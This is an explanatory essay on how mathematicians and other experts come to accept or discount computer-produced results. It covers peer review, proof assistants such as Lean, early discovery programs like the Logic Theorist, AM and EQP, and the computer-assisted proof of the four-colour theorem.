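# How Expert Communities Accept or Discount Machine-Produced Results

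## What it means to accept a result

A machine-produced result is a proof, prediction, design or discovery whose decisive part came from a computer. The first date from the 1950s, when programs began to prove theorems of elementary logic. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Specialists have had to decide whether to believe each such result, whether to use it and how much to value it.

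A community accepts a result when it treats the result as settled and builds on it. Acceptance can be partial. For example, mathematicians may agree that a theorem is true even though none of them can explain why. The baseline for judging machine-produced results is how experts treat each other's results, which is less strict than outsiders tend to assume.

### From blackboard to textbook

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) described how mathematicians come to accept a new theorem. A mathematician usually explains the idea to colleagues first and, if they find it believable, writes it up and circulates a draft. A journal editor then sends a polished version to referees, specialists who advise on whether to publish it. After publication, other people restate the proof in their own terms, generalise the theorem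 and use it in larger arguments, and confidence grows if no contradiction turns up. One of their examples was forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in the 1960s to prove a theorem about sets. Hardly anyone understood it at first, but others translated it into algebra and connected it to familiar ideas in logic, and by 1979 graduate students in set theory were routinely learning it.

In the laboratory sciences, a referee cannot repeat the experiment while reviewing a paper, and so takes the apparatus and data largely on trust. Independent checks come later, when other researchers repeat the work or rely on it. A mathematics paper contains, at least in principle, everything needed to verify its result, so a referee could replicate the result by reading.

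Referees of mathematics papers seldom check a proof line by line, according to Greiffenhagen (2024), *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and on 100 technical referee reports. Most papers get a single referee because the work is too heavy to duplicate. The interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some remembered taking weeks. They looked for the places where they knew, from trying the problem themselves, that the difficulty had to be, and they skipped steps that seemed plausible. They rarely found a fatal mistake. Much more often they found a step they could not follow, and it was then unclear whether the author or the referee was at fault. One interviewee said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty".

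Editors of mathematics journals disagree about what referees should check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) wrote to 27 editors and got 13 answers. Of the eleven who answered the question about checking proofs, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted them to check some. On average, the editors guessed that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Guesses from thirteen people are weak evidence for any particular number, but the larger interview study is broadly consistent with them.

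Most of the assurance therefore comes after publication, as others use the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of several famous problems, built this into its rules. A solution must appear in a refereed outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

Journal publication is also neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance, as *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) shows with two cases. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians checked it and filled in the details in long written accounts, and the field accepted it. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, appeared in 2021 in a refereed journal of which he is chief editor, though a committee that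 excluded him decided to publish it. Three years earlier, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and the field has not accepted the proof.

### Five questions in one word

The word "accepted" covers several judgements at once. Fukui separates five that an editor implicitly puts to a referee:

- Correctness: is the argument free of gaps?
- Fidelity: does the paper prove what it says it proves?
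- Significance: is the result new, and does it matter?
- Understanding: can other people read the proof, check it and use it?
- Credit: who gets the jobs, prizes and attention that follow from publication?

Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics. Nobody refereed his paper, as he says on its first page, and AI agents helped him draft it. The list does not depend on his standing, though, because journals already separate some of these questions. Greiffenhagen writes in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* that editors at the top journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on whether a paper is important, and have the paper checked for correctness only if that opinion is favourable.

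The bundle held together well enough while the same people usually found a proof, understood it and explained it. Computers loosen it.

### What a proof assistant checks

In a computer-assisted proof, such as the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, a program carries out more steps than people could do by hand. Readers can follow the human part of the argument but have to trust the program for the rest.

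A formal proof is written in a formal system, in enough detail that a program can check every step. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes the ingredients of such a system: an alphabet of symbols, a grammar for meaningful sentences, axioms that need no proof, and rules for deducing further sentences from them. It must also be possible to decide in a finite time whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs unaided, because they require so much detail. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking them. The main ones are Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

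Take the statement that the square of an odd number is odd. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. On paper the proof is one line:

n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

In a proof assistant, the user first writes the statement in the formal language. To prove that n² is odd when n = 2k + 1, the user must then supply a number m for which n² = 2m + 1, here 2k² + 2k, and justify the equation. Expanding the square and collecting terms use rules of arithmetic already in the software's library, and automatic routines find most of these steps. The kernel, the small core of the program that accepts or rejects each step, then checks the finished proof. If the user had supplied 2k² + k by mistake, the two sides would differ by 2k and the kernel would reject any proof of the equation.

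The arrangement matters because the kernel rejects bad steps, so the automatic routines, or an AI system that writes the whole proof, need not be reliable. Readers have to trust only the kernel and the axioms. But kernels can have bugs too. One came to light in Lean's kernel in 2026, which is one reason to run important proofs through several independently written checkers.

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes two lines of Lean stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only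 an attempted proof. An error that turns a hard theorem into an easy true one is more dangerous, because the easy theorem has a valid proof, which the kernel accepts. According to Lean's reference manual, the value of a check therefore depends on the formal statement meaning what people intend. For high-stakes cases, the manual describes a stricter procedure in which somebody writes the statement beforehand and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

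A kernel, then, settles one of Fukui's five questions, correctness, and helps with another, fidelity, but contributes nothing to the other three. An episode from before the recent AI systems shows that correctness can be checked without full understanding. In December 2020 Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked the users of Lean to check one of his own theorems, about which he had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin finished the check in July 2022. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

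### Belief as a social process

People have long disputed whether such a check should count as acceptance. De Millo and his co-authors were attacking program verification, the effort to prove by formal logic that software does what its specification requires. They based their case on mathematical practice, arguing that mathematicians make errors all the time and that other mathematicians, not symbolic logic, correct them. They told of two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who reached contradictory results through long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group produced another proof, which agreed with the Americans.

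On this account, a proof is a message that people come to believe by passing it on, reworking it and using it. A formal verification cannot go through that process because it runs to thousands of lines that nobody wants to read, so people could believe it only "as a pure act of faith".

By 2012 Georges Gonthier's team had formalised the odd order theorem, a central result in the theory of finite groups, although De Millo and colleagues had thought that formal proofs of serious theorems would be hopelessly long. Their paper's tone has also drawn criticism. Lipton (2019) took the title *A Polemical Overreach?* from a complaint by a colleague of the editor who was reprinting the paper as a classic. One of the paper's less famous objections has held up better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. This is the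 fidelity problem, which the paper raised decades before Buzzard's two lines of Lean. The social process also continues with kernels, because people still decide which kernel deserves trust, who writes the statement and whose files are worth the computing time.

### Understanding as the product

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, asked what mathematicians accomplish and answered that "what we are producing is human understanding". As a comparison, he described a beginner at the computer who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list was not what he wanted. Thurston could therefore interpret the quarrel over the four-colour theorem as a wish to understand the proof, with little real doubt that it was correct.

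His most telling evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. His papers were too hard to learn from, and students heard that he was "cleaning it out". Good questions remained, but few people still understood enough to work on them. If correct theorems from one very productive person can drive people out of a field, a large supply of correct theorems from machines might do the same.

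Thurston had a stake in the argument. His essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited one of his own great results as an insight without a fully published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that a mathematician of his power might get all the understanding he needed from conversation, but that he should be careful about extrapolating from himself to others. This is a fair point, because people outside the inner circle of a field need written results they can rely on, and for them a checked proof that nobody can explain is still very useful.

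The philosophical dispute is about what makes an ordinary proof good. Many philosophers hold that it is good because it stands for a formal proof that somebody could write out. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, think this is backwards. Logicians built formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already used, so it is unsurprising that good proofs can usually be formalized. They conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong for anyone who needs to know whether a particular statement is true, but it is a reasonable warning against measuring mathematical progress by the number of theorems proved.

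### Two ways to be wrong

A community can mistakenly accept a wrong result or mistakenly discount a correct one. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mistaken discounting nearly kept the Arrow–Debreu theorem, a central result of mathematical economics, out of *Econometrica* in 1953. Cecil Phipps, the mathematician the journal had picked to check the argument thoroughly, strongly opposed publication. The editors published it anyway, and Geist and colleagues recount that economists accepted the theorem very quickly.

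Discounting means giving a result less weight than its evidence alone justifies, because a machine produced it or because of who announced it. Doubting a source is not always discounting, because a track record is evidence of a kind. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees read new authors more closely than established ones. Suppose one in fifty earlier claims of some type turned out to be right. The odds that the next one is right are then 1 to 49, and a specialist can sensibly ignore it. Now suppose that claim passes a check that every correct proof passes but only one in a thousand incorrect proofs does. The odds become 1,000 to 49, or about 20 to 1 in favour. A specialist who still gives it even odds because a machine wrote it is discounting it.

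When mathematicians discover that they accepted a result by mistake, there is a retraction, or at least a story that they tell each other. A result that everybody wrongly ignored is recorded only if somebody later goes back to it, so the known cases probably understate how often results are wrongly ignored.

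## Early programs credited with discoveries, 1956 to 1996

In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube computer in Princeton to decide statements about adding whole numbers. Davis (2001) recalled in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that its "great triumph" was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Nobody called that a discovery, but three later programs, the Logic Theorist (1956), AM (1976) and EQP (1996), did get credit for discoveries. Logicians soon outdid the Logic Theorist, AI researchers argued for years about what AM had done, and hardly anybody disputed EQP's proof.

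### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted to understand how people solve problems. They took their test material only from the opening part of *Principia Mathematica*, the three volumes in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. That part covers the propositional calculus, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Whitehead and Russell start with five axioms and deduce the rest by a few rules, chiefly that B follows from A and "A implies B".

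In principle a program could generate every possible proof until it found the right one. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm and thought it hopeless. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from its goal, the statement it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the goal if suitable expressions replaced its letters. If it found none, it looked for a theorem "A implies B" whose second half matched the goal, and made A the new goal. If the goal was "A implies C" and it already had "A implies B", it could also try to prove "B implies C". Newell, Shaw and Simon called these methods heuristic, meaning that they often work but are not guaranteed to.

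The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. In most of the 14 failures, it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove Theorem 2.45, which says that if "p or q" is false then p is false. Simon told a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, according to an obituary quoted in Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*.

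The claim to a discovery rests on theorem 2.85, for which the program found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's. The theorem states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, points out that this is easy to see. If p is true, the conclusion holds. If p is false, "p or q" is equivalent to q and "p or r" to r, so the assumption becomes "q implies r". Whitehead and Russell's proof used six steps and three earlier theorems, so it could be shortened.

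Newell, Shaw and Simon sent the new proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in a paper that named the program as an author, and the journal rejected it. Two explanations circulate, and Pratt could confirm neither. One is that the journal would not publish a proof with a computer program as coauthor. The other is that the editors thought a new proof of such an elementary theorem was not worth printing, and may not even have noticed who the coauthor was. Only the first would count as discounting a machine's result, since rejecting a paper because its theorem is trivial is ordinary editorial judgement. Pratt doubts that logicians had much reason to care about theorem 2.85, but he grants that the journal could have published the paper for its historical importance, because it was the first time a program had improved on a published proof. The journal did review another paper on the Logic Theorist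 in September 1957, and the reviewer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, complained about the lack of precise definitions.

The logician Hao Wang did more to damage the standing of Newell, Shaw and Simon's program. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for the propositional calculus on an IBM 704, and reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang 1960). His program proved more than 200 theorems of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading input and printing. It proved the 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute without the reading and printing, and took three seconds on theorem 2.45.

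His method was to strip out the connecting words one at a time. In the lines below, the arrow means that if everything on its left is true, then at least one thing on its right is true. For theorem 2.45 the program went through these steps:

not (P or Q) → not P

→ not P, P or Q

P → P or Q

P → P, Q

A statement that begins with "not" moves across the arrow without the "not", and an "or" on the right becomes a comma. In the last line P is on both sides, so the line is true whatever P and Q mean, and the theorem follows. Every step removes one connective, so the procedure always stops, with either a proof or a counterexample. It needs no ingenuity, and Wang wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed "even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife".

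Wang conceded that people would call the comparison unfair, and to some extent it was. Davis thought Wang had not quite understood that Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model how a person looks for a proof, not to generate proofs efficiently. But the three had invited the criticism by writing as if the British Museum algorithm were the only alternative to heuristics. They seem not to have known that Emil Post's 1921 work already contained a simple method for turning a truth table, which tests a statement under every combination of true and false, into a proof in the style of *Principia*.

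The Logic Theorist deserved to be discounted as a contribution to logic, since nobody had doubted theorem 2.85 and a routine procedure could prove every theorem in the chapter. But it deserved more credit as a program than Wang gave it, because many later theorem provers adopted its backward chaining and its way of breaking a goal into smaller ones. Wang played down his own success just as much. He later proved all of the nearly 400 theorems in the purely logical part of *Principia*, then explained that this was possible only because every one of them has an especially simple logical form.

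In another experiment, which drew less attention, Wang had a program generate propositions and keep the nontrivial theorems. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 propositions and stored about 1,000. Proving theorems had turned out to be easier to program than picking out the interesting ones, and Wang was disappointed that his tests for triviality had let too many through.

### AM

Douglas Lenat took on that second problem in his doctoral work at Stanford. His program AM, finished in 1976, started from about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and searched for new concepts and for patterns among them. It was not given a theorem to prove, and it did not prove any.

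AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, and it made new concepts by altering or combining those programs. For example, a program that checks whether two lists have the same length can represent the equality of two numbers. An agenda held possible next tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and each task had a numerical priority based on the reasons for doing it. AM took the task with the highest priority, carried it out using the heuristic rules that applied, and added any new tasks those rules generated to the agenda. Other rules scored each new concept for usefulness and interest, and these scores affected the priorities of later tasks.

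Lenat reported that AM had progressed from lists to numbers, then to multiplication and divisors. One rule was to examine extreme cases, so AM examined numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, the primes. It then found that its examples factored into primes in only one way, and that even numbers seemed to be sums of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. The AI community was impressed and in 1977 gave Lenat its Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young researchers.

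Mathematicians already knew everything AM had found, so the only interest was in how AM had found it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, compared the thesis's account of the program with what the program must have done, and could not reconcile the two. Lenat had described a simple control loop and some 240 separate rules. But some rules had conditions that depended on what AM had already tried, and it was unclear where other rules were stored or when they ran. Ritchie and Hanna treated AM as an example of a wider fault in AI research, where people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating their theoretical content.

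Lenat conceded most of his critics' specific points. He had often combined several published rules into one when coding them, so AM really had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He maintained that he had described the control loop accurately. He also argued that the thesis could not have been too vague, because his critics had guessed correctly wherever it was vague. Most importantly, he conceded that some obscure passages about manipulating Lisp code were central to how AM worked.

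*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, mainly argues that mathematical functions translate into very short Lisp programs, so a small change to a program that defines a useful concept often yields another useful concept. This helps explain AM's results, but it moves much of the credit from AM's rules to the language Lenat wrote them in. Lenat also contributed when he read the output, because he knew what a prime number was and could recognise the concept in a few lines of Lisp that AM had labelled differently.

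Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts, because he thought AM had run out of useful rules as it moved into new territory. In *EURISKO*, he called this AM's "ultimate failure". Eurisko's best-known success was helping him design the fleets that won American tournaments of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. He put his own share of the credit at about 60 per cent. Heuristics proved much harder than mathematical concepts to improve through small changes to code, because most of the altered rules were useless.

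At MIT, Ken Haase rebuilt Eurisko under the name Cyrano to study how such programs work. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a behavioural success but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain why it succeeded in some places and failed in others.

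Experts were right to discount AM, but they did so late, and their early enthusiasm was closer to mistaken acceptance. Readers can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but readers of Lenat's thesis had to take his word for how the discoveries came about, and for eight years most did.

### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to axiomatise it. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". The first two equations are the familiar laws that the order of a sum and its grouping do not matter. The third is:

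n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

It expresses the fact that "x and not y" together with "x and y" make up the whole of x. Huntington's student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace this third one:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In ordinary logic this is true because "x or y" and "x or not y" can both hold only if x does. The harder question is whether any operations + and n that satisfy the first two equations and Robbins's must also obey the rest of Boolean algebra. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could answer it. Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians of the century, gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues. Looking for a small counterexample was no use, because every finite system that satisfies the three equations is Boolean.

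In the early 1980s, Steve Winker worked on the problem with the theorem-proving group at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. With hints from computer searches, he proved by hand that it would be enough to show that every such system contains two elements c and d for which n(c + d) = n(c). The problem stayed at that point until William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote EQP, a program that reasons only with equations.

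EQP assumed that no such c and d existed and looked for a contradiction. Its basic move was to replace equals by equals. For example, take Robbins's equation and put n(u + v) in place of x and n(u + n(v)) in place of y. The part that read n(x + y) is now n(n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))), and by Robbins's equation itself that is simply u. The result is a new equation:

n(u + n(n(u + v) + n(n(u + n(v))))) = n(u + v)

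EQP could then combine the new equation with the old one, and keep combining the results. The equations multiply quickly and get longer, so success depends on which ones the program keeps and which it works on next. McCune built the two laws about order and grouping into the way EQP matched expressions. EQP then didn't have to store every rearrangement, but two expressions could match in an enormous number of ways. He therefore let EQP use only the simplest matches, although this could have left it unable to find any proof. According to McCune's own entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Robbins equation*, the restriction cut the inferences from a pair of equations "in some cases from millions to tens".

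McCune ran fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of computing in all. The successful search took eight days on a single processor, used about 30 megabytes of memory and produced a fifteen-line proof. It finished on 10 October 1996 while running in the background, and nobody noticed until the next day.

McCune (1996) announced the result that month on a web page, *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, where he cautioned that "proofs found by programs are always questionable." He used EQP's proof to guide an older Argonne program, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter wrote out every step, and a third program, simple enough for people to inspect, checked the steps. McCune put Winker's lemmas through the same process. Other people checked the proof by hand and with their own software. By 15 October, five days after the run ended, McCune was talking to Robbins by telephone.

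Experts could accept the result this quickly because they did not need to trust EQP. The statement was a line of algebra that nobody could misread, so there was no doubt that EQP had proved the right thing, and the proof fitted on a page. Working through it was still unpleasant. Aaronson writes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that the substitutions were so strange that no human being had found them in 60 years, but their strangeness did not make them hard to verify. Beeson recalls no argument over whether the proof was acceptable, like the one the four-colour theorem had provoked twenty years earlier.

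### The reception of EQP's proof

The *New York Times* reported the Robbins proof on its front page on 10 December 1996, under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". The article said that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it" and that it gave computers their first toehold in pure mathematics. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* objected to the claim that the conjectures computers had proved before were easy, since many had been quite difficult. It added that the theorem had a few theoretical applications and no practical ones that anyone there knew of.

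Burkhead (1996) was among the readers who were unimpressed. In *breakthrough in AI*, a post to a mailing list on the day the article appeared, he agreed that the conjecture was not a toy problem but placed it on the fringe between mathematics and logic. He wrote that proving a theorem about Boolean algebra was different from proving one about complex analysis, and that people had supplied the conjecture and written all the programs. These were fair reasons for not expecting much more from EQP's successors any time soon, and the next decades bore him out. But they have no bearing on how good this result was, and most mathematicians who prove a famous conjecture did not think of it themselves either.

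The charge of "brute force" is harder to assess because the phrase is vague. It is wrong if it means that EQP tried every possibility, since the program discarded nearly all the possible inferences, and McCune spent much of his effort deciding which to discard. The solution was automatic in that he did not know it beforehand, but he wrote that "it was not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button", in a passage quoted in Marciszewski's *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (1997). He watched the output, adjusted the settings and ran the program again. The charge is accurate if it means only that EQP processed symbols without understanding them and got through far more equations than a person could. In that sense it concerns who should get the credit, and McCune deserves a good deal of it.

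People learned less from the proof than they might have hoped. McCune soon published simpler versions and got EQP to derive Huntington's equation without Winker's condition. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, rewrote Boolean algebra in a new notation so that human readers could fill in the proof and follow it. Yet every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics says that careful study had given "little insight into the nature of the problem". For anyone who agrees with Thurston that mathematics exists to produce understanding, that was a good reason to value the theorem less, though not to doubt it.

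### Moving the task out of reach

Beeson also reports that some people questioned whether human mathematicians had ever tried their hardest on the Robbins problem. Nobody seems to have raised this doubt while the problem was open and Tarski was giving it to people to work on. This is an example of what AI researchers sometimes call the AI effect. They complain that once a machine can do something, people decide that it never took intelligence, as happened with arithmetic and later chess. When Simon sent Russell a paper on the Logic Theorist in 1956, Russell answered that he could well believe that "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine", in the words of Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004). He may have been complimenting the machine, or he may have thought that deductive logic didn't take much intelligence.

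Sometimes the reclassification is right. Wang justified his with a procedure of eleven simple rules that anybody could follow without thinking and that settled every theorem in the chapter. People learned something about the propositional calculus that would have been true even if no computer had run the procedure. Lenat and Brown likewise found something about Lisp that made AM's record less surprising. Nobody had a similar explanation for the Robbins conjecture. No routine method for such problems emerged in 1996, and the only new fact about the conjecture was that a program had proved it. Beeson replied to people who thought it must have been easy all along that none of them had found a proof.

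## The four-colour theorem

Twenty years before EQP's one-page proof of the Robbins conjecture, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that no human could check in full. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that neighbouring countries differ in colour. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie had asked in 1852 whether four colours were always enough, after colouring a map of the English counties.

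### A false proof that people could read

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours would be enough for any map with fewer countries. He then tried to show that this map could not exist.

Kempe proved that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose that the minimal map has a country with exactly four. Shrinking that country to a point leaves a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. If the four neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of connected red and green countries. If this chain does not include the green neighbour,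 swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the blue neighbour then cannot reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping blue and yellow along it turns the blue neighbour yellow and frees blue. In every case four colours are enough, so the minimal map cannot contain a country with exactly four neighbours.

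When a country has five neighbours, one colour can appear twice among them, and Kempe needed two swaps to free a colour. Each swap is sound by itself, but Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that doing both can leave neighbouring countries with the same colour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), he was slow to report the error, partly because he admired the argument. A separate proof that Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880 also stood for eleven years before it was shown to be flawed.

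Kempe's proof was short and elegant, and any mathematician could have checked it by hand in an afternoon. It is a useful comparison for a computer proof because it shows how long an error can survive in an argument that everyone can read.

### Unavoidable sets

Kempe's strategy was sound, and every later proof has used it. A configuration is a small arrangement of countries, described by how many neighbours each one has. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest possible map that needs five colours. To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to find an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible. Kempe's set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours, and he failed to prove reducibility only for the country with five.

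The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented a method for finding larger unavoidable sets, and Haken named it discharging. In their 1977 article for *Scientific American*, Appel and Haken illustrated it with a small example. Kempe had dealt with the other cases, so they assumed that every country has at least five neighbours and that no more than three countries meet at any point. They gave each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. By Euler's formula, the charges on the whole map add up to 12.

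Only the countries with five neighbours start with a positive charge. Let each of them pass 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more neighbours. Now suppose that no country with five neighbours touches another country with five or six. The final charges are then:

- Five neighbours: the country gives 1/5 to each of them and ends with 1 − 5/5 = 0.
- Six neighbours: it starts with 0 and receives nothing.
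- Seven neighbours: it starts with −1, so it would need contributions from at least six neighbours to end above 0. Among six of the seven countries in a ring, some two must touch, and the assumption rules that out.
- Eight or more neighbours: it ends with at most 6 − k + k/5, which is −2/5 when k is 8 and lower for larger k.

No country ends with a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. Every such map must therefore contain a country with five neighbours that touches another country with five or six. Paul Wernicke proved this in 1904, but nobody could show that either of these two pairs is reducible. Appel and Haken had to keep changing the rules for moving charge until they found a set whose members were all reducible. The set had far more members than Wernicke's, and they were much bigger.

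### Reducible configurations

George Birkhoff found a larger reducible configuration in 1913. It is a diamond of four countries, each with five neighbours, surrounded by a ring of six other countries. As Wilson explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, there are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond immediately, and the other fifteen extend after colour swaps like Kempe's.

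Thomas's 1998 survey, *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, uses one of the fifteen colourings as its worked example. If the ring countries are numbered from 1 to 6, starting at one tip of the diamond, their colours are red, blue, red, green, red, blue. Three of the countries inside the diamond all touch each other, and each also touches both red and blue, so only green and yellow are left for three countries that need different colours.

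One can resolve this by tracing the chain of red and yellow countries that starts at country 1 and runs outside the diamond. If the chain does not reach country 3, swapping red and yellow along it turns country 1 yellow, and the diamond can then be coloured. If the chain does reach country 3, it separates country 2 from countries 4 and 6. Swapping blue and green along the chain from country 2 then gives red, green, red, green, red, blue, which also extends to the diamond.

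A computer can do this for every colouring of the ring, but the number of colourings rises quickly with the size of the ring, from 31 for six countries to 199,291 for fourteen. Appel and Haken estimated that each extra country in the ring multiplied the computing time by about four.

In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, discovered that the whole theorem would follow if a single configuration with a ring of fourteen was reducible by swaps alone. Heesch recognised it from his list of reducible configurations, and rumours of a proof spread around the world. Shimamoto asked for the configuration to be checked again. After 26 hours, the computer check showed that it was not reducible by swaps alone.

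### The proof of 1976

Haken and Appel started work together in 1972. For three years they used a program to try out discharging rules, and by 1975 it was combining the tricks they had given it in ways they had not foreseen and that were often cleverer than their own. They then wanted changes that would have required rewriting the program, so they abandoned it and did the final discharging by hand. In the finished proof, the computer tested reducibility. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) emphasises that the reducibility program only verified a finite list of cases that earlier steps had picked out.

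The final procedure had 487 discharging rules. Appel and Haken analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand and more than 2,000 configurations by machine. The computation took 1,200 hours on three computers. They estimated that a person working a 40-hour week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

Sources give different sizes for the unavoidable set, mainly because it kept shrinking. Wilson gives 1,936 configurations for the version that Appel and Haken circulated in July 1976, 1,482 for the published paper and 1,405 for a later revision. Thomas gives 1,476, and *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, an anniversary blog post, gives 1,834. The exact number matters little, since one configuration can often replace several others.

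Appel was about to leave for a sabbatical in France, so he and Haken had five weeks to check everything. His daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days to repair. Appel and Haken chose a local journal, the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, partly so that they could suggest expert referees. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging, and Frank Allaire, who had hoped to finish his own proof within months, refereed the reducibility. The referees tested the reducibility calculations with a separate program.

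### What people objected to

Haken presented the proof at a large mathematics meeting in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the talk, expected an ovation but heard polite applause. Many mathematicians said they were uneasy about a proof that relied on more than 1,000 hours of computing, and some suggested, or perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained a hidden error. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the *New York Times* at first declined to cover the story because proofs of the theorem "were all false anyway". People outside mathematics could be more trusting. Rutherford (2026), in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*, describes a geography lesson at an English secondary school in autumn 1976 in which the teacher stated the theorem as fact.

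Other critics were willing to suppose that the theorem was true, but Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained that the proof did not explain why. He said the answer appeared as "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because an unavoidable set of reducible configurations simply turned out to exist. Appel himself agreed that a clean, elegant proof would have been nicer.

The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that they had settled the problem by "a totally inappropriate means", and that first-rate mathematicians would no longer look for a decent proof, because they could not be the first to prove the theorem. His complaint about incentives resembles Thurston's story of how Thurston's own theorems led other mathematicians to leave a field. The department head may have been right about some people's motives, but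 several groups later looked for better proofs.

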